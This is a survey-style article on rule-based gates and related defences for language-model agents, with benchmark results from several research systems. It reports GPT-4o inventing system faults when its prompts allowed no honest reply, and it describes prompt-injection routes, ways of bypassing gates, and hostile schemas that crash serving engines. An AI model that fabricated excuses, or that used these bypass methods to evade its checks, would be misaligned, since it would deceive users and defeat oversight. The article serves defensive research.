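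Supplying the facts did not reliably help. In six trials, the researchers gave the agent the correct balance partway through. The agent passed the balance on when it had not yet made anything up, and hedged when it had made something up once. In the four trials where it had made something up at least twice, it ignored the balance. The researchers ran each condition only once, and two of those four trials were at level 7, where the prompt forbade retractions.

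The evidence is limited to one older model and a few unusually long, hostile conversations, and the researchers have not released their code or data. The prompts also encouraged the behaviour, with each level adding to the ones before it. Level 2 permitted plausible explanations, level 3 hinted at excuses of this kind, and level 7 supplied examples, along with fragments of error messages that the agent completed. GPT-4o made up the details, but the idea of giving an excuse came from its instructions. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how often deployed agents do this.

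Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that when the rules conflict, rejecting a reply and explaining why could make matters worse, because the model may then invent something to fix the stated problem. They suggest checking before each reply whether any reply could satisfy all the rules and, if none could, using a safe default or handing the conversation to a person. They have not tested either idea.

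A simpler precaution is to always accept an honest refusal. When the researchers repeated the experiment with agents from five departments of the bank, only the compliance officer invented no faults at level 5. Its formal manner let it say, truthfully, that it was not authorised to comment.

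## Do rule-based gates make agents safer and more reliable?

A gate stops every action its rules forbid, provided the rules are correct and nothing bypasses it. However, the agent may fail to finish its task when the gate blocks its preferred approach. In tests so far, gates have raised success rates mainly where tools would otherwise have carried out forbidden actions without an error message.

Before a tool runs, the gate checks the proposed call and the current state, then allows the call, blocks it with a reason, or substitutes another action. The agent uses the tool's result or the gate's reason to plan its next step.

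Reddy and colleagues run several gates in a fixed order, and the first gate to reject a call supplies the reason for the rejection. The gates only read data and never call a model, so they add almost no running time.

### From shields to language agents

The idea of a rule-based gate comes from hardware design. Some chips are too complex for engineers to verify completely, so *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a "shield" that enforces a few critical rules while the chip runs. The shield monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. It corrects an output only when necessary, without delay, and changes as little as possible. An algorithm can build the shield from the rules alone, without analysing the whole design.

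*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may try dangerous actions. The developer writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions one such rule, which forbids choosing a particular action three times in a row. If a robot has turned left twice and chooses left again, the shield can substitute a right turn. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback was that somebody had to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

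Shields also rely on assumptions that don't suit language agents. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SiLR* that even the more flexible later versions assume a fixed set of actions and need either a backup policy or a way to predict an action's outcome. If a robot has four possible moves, a shield can test all four and substitute a safe one. A language agent's tool call can contain any text, so a shield can't list every alternative. A forbidden cancellation also has no obvious substitute, since cancelling a different booking would be worse. Gates for language agents therefore usually return a reason and leave the model to find another action, so recovery depends on the model.

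### Hand-written rules and rules from documents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing gate rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all be true) and an enforcement (the response). This one asks the user to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
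check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `is_to_family_member` is an ordinary function the developer supplies. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the task, run a predefined action, or report the violation to the model and have it plan a correction.

Researchers tested the language on 750 risky programming requests in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs didn't contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 91% of the other programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was false. The 91% figure may be inflated, because the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks.

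On household robot tasks, the rules cut the agent's completion of hazardous requests from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. Success on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet. This also blocks pouring on harmless objects that nobody thought to list, which may explain part of the loss.

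In driving simulations, the car obeyed the traffic laws tested in every run that used the rules. One rule, for example, resets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle is within ten metres. This method is close to the original shield because a car has known safe settings to fall back on.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs but only 71% of the robot hazards, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

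A rule can catch only the failures it describes. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) ran AgentSpec with three default rules, which covered deleting files, sending data out and accessing system files. The paper studied different failures, such as an agent drifting from its role or doing work nobody had requested.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) takes its rules from policy documents instead. GPT-4o extracts each policy, translates it into temporal logic and splits vague rules into smaller ones. When an agent proposes an action, the system collects the relevant facts with models and other tools, and a program checks the rules for that action.

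The final decision is not a hard rule, however. Some extracted rules are inaccurate, so enforcing all of them absolutely would block too many safe actions. ShieldAgent therefore learns a weight for each rule and compares two outcomes, one with the action and one without it. Each outcome's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The system allows the action if

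*P*(with the action) − *P*(without it) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold chosen by the user.

Suppose deleting a file breaks one rule and the two outcomes are otherwise equal. If the rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 0.12 with the deletion and 0.88 without it, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.1, they are 0.475 and 0.525, a difference of −0.05. With a threshold of −0.1, the system blocks the deletion in the first case and allows it in the second, even though the deletion breaks the rule in both.

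On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent's verdict was right about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Asking GPT-4o about each rule in turn gave the right verdict about 82% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Chen and colleagues also used ShieldAgent to guide an agent while it worked. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. These were the lowest and highest final rates across six sites, so on each site about a fifth to a half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

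### Four gates on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gates can improve task success as well as safety. They used the airline tasks, where 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures were silent errors in the database, as the first section described. Rerunning the agent doesn't fix these errors, because the transcript doesn't show which runs went wrong.

They wrote four gates, which block:

- cancellations that the policy doesn't allow;
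- baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against policy;
- any change to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

| Test | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
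| Airline, GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail | 64 | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Berkeley function calling | 200 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

For gpt-4o-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 21 percentage points. Tripling the number of runs hardly narrowed it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 different tasks. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five runs from 8% to 26%.

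In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gates check the database rather than the customer's story. Across several model settings, the agent solved the task in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

#### The firing share

A gate can affect a run only if it fires, meaning that it blocks something. Reddy and colleagues therefore approximate the overall gain as

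overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × average gain on those tasks.

With gpt-4o-mini, gates fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1% (19.2 points before rounding). Because they make up 52% of all tasks, they account for 10.0 points of the overall 12.4-point gain. Success on the other 24 tasks rose by 5.0 points, which accounts for the remaining 2.4 but could easily be chance. If the improvement hadn't come from gates firing, the two groups should have improved by similar amounts.

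The measured gain also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks selected because they tempt the agent into violations, the gain in the same runs was 30 points instead of 12.4.

#### One useful gate

To find out which gates helped, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the reference solution. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five, which included an extra gate for basic-economy tickets.

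| Gate | Times fired | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Removing the cancellation gate was the only change that lowered success. Effects of a few points could be chance in a test this size, so the table doesn't prove that the other gates did harm. But the baggage gate is clearly wrong, and it was part of the set that produced the headline result. A correct block prevents a wrong change to the database but doesn't complete the task. The passenger gate was right all nine times, yet success was higher without it.

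The gates were written from the policy and tested on a single set of tasks, so the gain may differ on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked, or how much of the gain came from the explanations given with each block.

#### Where the tools already check

In the retail version of the benchmark, the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. If an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, it gets an error and nothing changes. For these rules, a gate only repeats the tool's check. On eight retail tasks, success fell by 4.7 points with the gates, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Most of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

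On the Berkeley function-calling tasks, the gate checked whether each call matched its schema. It never triggered, so the 1.5-point drop there is variation between runs. A developer who controls the tools can put the rules inside them instead of using a separate gate.

#### A stronger model

GPT-5.2, from late 2025, still attempted forbidden changes. Gates fired on 18 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, while success on the others fell slightly, from 76.9% to 74.4%. The stronger model triggered the gates on fewer tasks, but its success rate on those tasks rose more, perhaps because it was better at finding an acceptable alternative after a rejection.

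This evidence is weaker than the gpt-4o-mini result. Reddy and colleagues haven't replicated it, and the confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. On three tasks where the gates fired, GPT-5.2 did worse with them than without them, so gates chosen for one model may block too much with another.

### When the gate crashes or runs out of attempts

A gate is a program and can crash. Reddy and colleagues made theirs fail-open, which means that the call goes through if the gate hits an error. This prevents bugs in the gate from blocking legitimate work, but it also means that the policy is not enforced when the gate fails. For example, if a reservation with a missing date crashes the cancellation gate, the agent can cancel it even if this violates the policy.

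A fail-closed gate blocks a tool call if the gate itself fails. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present *Agentao*, a runtime that manages an agent's permissions, and list fail-closed execution among the safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or publishing a document. They claim no formal guarantee for the system as a whole. A developer can also choose the behavior for each tool, so that after a crash a harmless search proceeds but a payment does not.

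Some gates allow forbidden actions even when they work as intended. The gate in *Think Before You Act* sends a rejected database change back to the agent for revision at most twice, then carries out the next proposal without checking it. An agent that keeps proposing the same forbidden change can therefore have it carried out on the third attempt.

*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that follow written procedures, called skills. The gate is fail-open. It also blocks actions that resemble past mistakes, but allows them if the agent proposes them again. Allowing the second attempt is sensible because lessons from past mistakes may not fit the present case, but it means this check does not enforce a hard rule.

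### How the 2026 systems compare

The 2026 systems measure different things, so their results don't form a ranking.

| System | Violations | Wrongful blocks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | No figure for violations that got through | 63 of 320 blocks, across five gates | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| *Think Before You Act* | 42 of 101 incorrect calls broke none of the gate's questions | One check flagged 26% of hand-offs in solved airline runs | GPT-4.1, airline tasks solved in all three runs: 36% → 46% |
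| Zhou and colleagues | 0 of 42,410 unsafe actions allowed | No figure | 1 of 21 → 21 of 21 |
| Lu and colleagues | No figure | No figure | 62.6% → 77.7% |

Policy gates in general can pass a call that follows the policy but isn't what the customer asked for. The questions in *Think Before You Act* mostly encode the airline's policy, so even perfect answers would have caught only 59 of the 101 incorrect calls and missed the other 42.

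The gate uses a model to answer these questions and ordinary code to check facts in the database. It counts an answer as a violation only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. In a small test with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 50% without the gate, 57% with only the model's answers, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with both. Most of the improvement seems to come from the code. Each setting had one run of 50 tasks, so the four-point difference between using only the code and using both is two tasks.

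The wrongful blocks in the table come from a separate check on hand-offs, which stops an agent from passing a customer to a human before trying the required steps. The researchers switched it off for the airline because it rejected so many hand-offs in successful runs. They kept it for a telephone company's support tasks, where agents often give up too early, and all eight models improved there. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend heavily on how customers respond.

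### What agents do after a block

When a gate blocks a step, an agent can look for a permitted alternative, give up, or try to reach the same result another way. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that replanned successfully. While analysing economic data, it tried to adjust for inflation before converting all the figures to the same frequency. The gate blocked the adjustment and reported the missing step, and the agent then converted the figures. Across 15 skills, agents used 7.8% more model turns and 8.7% more tokens with the system than without it.

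Most of the improvement seems to come from the suggestions and warnings that the system also gives the agent as it reaches each step. Average success was 62.6% for the agents alone, 65.3% for the system without this advice, and 77.7% for the full system. Putting all the guidance in the initial prompt gave 73.5%.

Sometimes a second attempt helps an agent regardless of why the gate blocked the first. *Think Before You Act* includes a control in which the gate sent back every database change once, whether or not the change broke a rule. This did not help GPT-4.1, but for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the real gate did. That model may benefit more from the chance to reconsider than from the rule check itself.

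Other agents don't recover after a rejection. With the gates on, gpt-4o-mini still failed two thirds of its runs on the tasks where they fired, including the task from the first section, where it kept getting the same rejection. *Think Before You Act* tries to break such loops by telling the agent, after a second rejection, to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again. An agent may also look for a way around the gate. In Ray's experiments, a few attacks succeeded only when a gate was present, though chance could explain them, and GPT-4o made up system faults when its instructions left it no acceptable reply.

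A gate can also make recovery impossible. Most gates are designed for a system that starts in an acceptable state and only has to stay there. Zhou and colleagues studied a simulated power grid that starts with overloaded lines, which take several actions to fix. A gate that accepts an action only if no line is overloaded afterward rejects every useful first step. With this gate, the agent failed to fix the grid in all 21 runs.

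The gate can be relaxed to accept any action that doesn't increase the total overload by more than a small margin. This allowed recovery in at most 9 of the 21 runs. The total can fall while one line gets much worse. For example, if an action changes two overloads of 10 units each to 19 and 0.1, the total drops from 20 to 19.1, but one overload nearly doubles. The gate may also accept an action that looks good at first but leaves the agent unable to clear some overloads later.

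Their own gate tries each action on a copy of the simulator and accepts it only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. The agent can propose up to three actions at each step, so after a rejection it can look for a better one from the same state. The agent recovered in all 21 runs with this gate and in one run without any gate.

The gate also allowed none of the 42,410 unsafe actions in a separate test, while gates based on a single combined score allowed 41–54% of them. This result is less surprising than it looks, because the test's definition of "unsafe" seems close to the gate's rule. The method needs a simulator that accurately predicts each action's effect, which a power company may have but a customer-service team probably doesn't.

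Even this gate can't supply the right action. In a second simulation, of energy management in buildings, the gate worked the same way for four models, but one of them, Gemma-3-12B, recovered in only 10 of 15 runs. In the scenario where Gemma failed, the gate accepted everything the model proposed, but the model never proposed the final action.

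## Does the guarantee hold under attack?

A sound check on a decidable rule holds whatever an attacker writes in the prompt. Suppose a gate allows a transfer only if the amount is below 500. An attacker may persuade the model to propose a transfer of 5,000, but the gate compares the amount with 500 and rejects the call. The check covers only the call that the gate examined, so the payment system has to execute that same call and read the amount in the same currency.

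An attacker therefore has to target something else:

- the facts that the rule uses, such as a list of approved payees;
- the content of an allowed output, such as a lie in a well-formed email;
- actions that don't pass through the gate;
- the filter's own code.

The best-known attack on agents is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark Ray used, simulates these attacks with 70 tools and 97 ordinary tasks. Its original version had 27 goals for the attacker, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger.

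An attacker can bypass the gate without tampering with it by changing the facts it relies on. If a rule allows payments only to saved payees, anyone who can add a payee can get around it. If a classifier supplies the fact, an attacker can alter the text the classifier reads. In Ray's tests, such changes sharply raised the miss rate of most judges.

### Every action has to pass the check

Complete mediation is the requirement that every action pass through the check. The term comes from computer security, where Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it in 1975 as a design principle for protecting information. Their principle requires a system to check every access to every object. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change in the meantime.

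Complete mediation is difficult for agents because their set of possible actions keeps growing. Jin and colleagues say that plugins, skills, sub-agents and outside tool servers can give an agent more powers than the user expected. Their runtime sends tools from all these sources through one permission system.

A gate can also miss some tool calls because of how a developer installs it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that can run as a separate server between an agent and its tools. This setup requires no change to the agent's code, but the server can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools because those calls never reach it. Installing the gate as a library inside the agent covers the built-in tools too, but requires a few lines of code.

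A developer may also exempt read-only tools because they change nothing, but requesting a web page sends information to whoever runs the site. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested attacks that used read-only tools this way. With no defence, 85 of 168 attempts succeeded. With Progent set to allow all read-only tools, 21 succeeded. None succeeded against their own system, CapLite, which checks the destination of every read.

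### Rules about meaning

Theorists have proved limits on how well any filter can enforce rules about what an output means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts, from syntactic rules, such as a ban on a list of words.

Their first argument is that a filter for malicious software has to work out from a program's text what the program will do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows a sound but incomplete checker, which rejects every program it can't verify, including some harmless ones.

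Their second argument covers outputs of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
2. The filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse.
3. A coded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original, if the user can decode it.

For any allowed output and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden text into the allowed one. The allowed output could therefore be the forbidden text in encoded form, and the filter has to reject it. This is true of every allowed output, so the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

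Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although a model with a code interpreter makes fewer. The argument also seems weak for a code tailored to one text, because anyone who has such a code already has most of the text.

Glukhov and colleagues add that an attacker can sometimes assemble a forbidden result from outputs that are each allowed. This affects syntactic rules too. For example, ten transfers of 499 all pass a limit of 500 per transfer, so a developer who wants to limit the total has to write a rule for that.

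*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with limited computing time. Its main theorem is that, for some models, no prompt filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's weights and that there are many different harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues justify assuming that the filter is faster than the model by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would need its own safeguard.

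Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters. For any model, there is another model of similar speed, and a definition of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They point out that the problem arises only where harm is hard to judge, because an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

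These theorems show only that some models defeat filters. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

Neither paper's results affect the rule "amount below 500", because it checks a number in a known field, not what the number means. A payment of 437 complies even if the payer and payee have agreed that 437 is a coded message. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the gate doesn't have to predict what a program will do, and comparing two numbers takes so little time that a puzzle can't hide a violation. But the rule checks only the amount, so it doesn't determine whether a payment is fraudulent.

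### Attacks on the filter's own code

Many services let users supply the schemas or patterns that a constrained-decoding engine must compile before it can build masks. Security advisories describe several ways a hostile schema could stall or crash vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, or the engines it relies on.

Some flaws made compilation too slow. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports that vLLM passed users' regular expressions to XGrammar and Outlines without a time limit, so a single hostile pattern could hang part of the server. Outlines checked patterns for unsupported features but not for complexity. According to Rapid7, vLLM 0.24.0 fixes the problem. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes an XGrammar release whose new optimiser was extremely slow on very large grammars. The next release fixed this.

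Others involved rules that refer to themselves or contain many nested layers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-57809* (2025) describes grammars that sent XGrammar into endless recursion, and GCVE's *GHSA-5CMR-4PX5-23PC* (2025) lists version 0.1.21 as fixing this. Extremely deep nesting could also crash XGrammar or exhaust its memory, according to Safety's *xgrammar vulnerable to DoS via multi-layer nesting*.

XGrammar and Outlines both run faster by caching compiled grammars, but a stream of requests with different schemas could fill the server's memory through XGrammar (GitLab, *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9*, 2025) or its disk through Outlines (NVD, *CVE-2025-29770 Detail*). OSV (2025) links to the patches for the memory flaw.

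One crash could happen by accident. Miggo explains that a misspelled type name in a schema could trigger an error that vLLM didn't handle. Before the patch, vLLM's validation step passed some malformed schemas on to XGrammar.

All of these flaws let an attacker interrupt the service, and none of the advisories describes invalid output getting past a mask. But if a system generates text without a mask when compilation fails, the crash also removes the guarantee. Developers can reduce the risk by accepting only their own schemas, or by limiting compilation time, schema size and cache space. Anthropic, for example, limits compilation time.

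### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some systems limit the harm from prompt injection by controlling where untrusted text can go. Google DeepMind introduced a prominent one, CaMeL, in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it uses two models and an interpreter:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
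2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or a web page, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

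Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and email him the time of a meeting. A message planted in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it can supply a false address. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks the email, but it does so even when the address is genuine, which prevents the agent from completing a legitimate task.

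Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the failures, the model's program didn't do what the user wanted, and in at least 17, the policies blocked the program. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't run an unprotected agent for comparison, but Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks.

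CaMeL also takes more preparation and computation. The privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output without having seen any, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that every tool's output format therefore had to be documented to get reasonable results. With GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

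Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak past CaMeL's tags, in one case through ordinary code around the tracked program, which the tracking doesn't cover. They built an agent on a small programming language and used a proof checker to prove that the language's tracking is correct. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

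An attacker may also want the agent to skip a required step, such as disconnecting an infected computer from the network. A gate can't force an action, but CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, so CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check every path through the program for required steps. If one is missing, CaMeLoT has the model repair the program before any tool runs. In a test on security work, it caught all seven faulty programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen the test's rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

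### Removing permissions the task doesn't need

Progent limits harm by allowing only the tool calls that the current task needs. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools for this. A solver then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise the system applies it automatically. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the gate blocks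 the forwarding unless someone approves a wider policy.

Permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker deceives the model. The initial policy may still be wrong, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's security depends on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only the agent's written reply and attacks that use only permitted calls, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product.

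With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task success. In this test the system automatically approved every change that widened the policy, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the 1.0% result. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

### What protection costs smaller models

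Xu and colleagues compared these designs on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model wrote its own Progent policies and CaMeL programs.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

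Progent did worse here than in its developers' tests, probably because weaker models wrote the policies. The policies blocked many of the changes agents attempted but still let attacks through. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, because larger models followed planted instructions more often. CaMeL's main problem was programs that didn't run, which affected 68% of tasks with one model.

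In CapLite, ordinary code rather than a model derives the rules from the tools' descriptions. Before the agent reads any tool results, it has to list every change it will make. Every recipient, amount and destination must appear in the user's request or be confirmed by the user. Injected text therefore can't add or redirect a payment.

These results come from Xu and colleagues, who designed CapLite, so independent tests would be useful. CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent, largely because small models planned badly. Its guarantee doesn't cover the text of messages or of the final reply. CapLite doesn't defend against attacks that only aim to put a particular sentence in that reply, and the attack count leaves out 20 such test cases per model.
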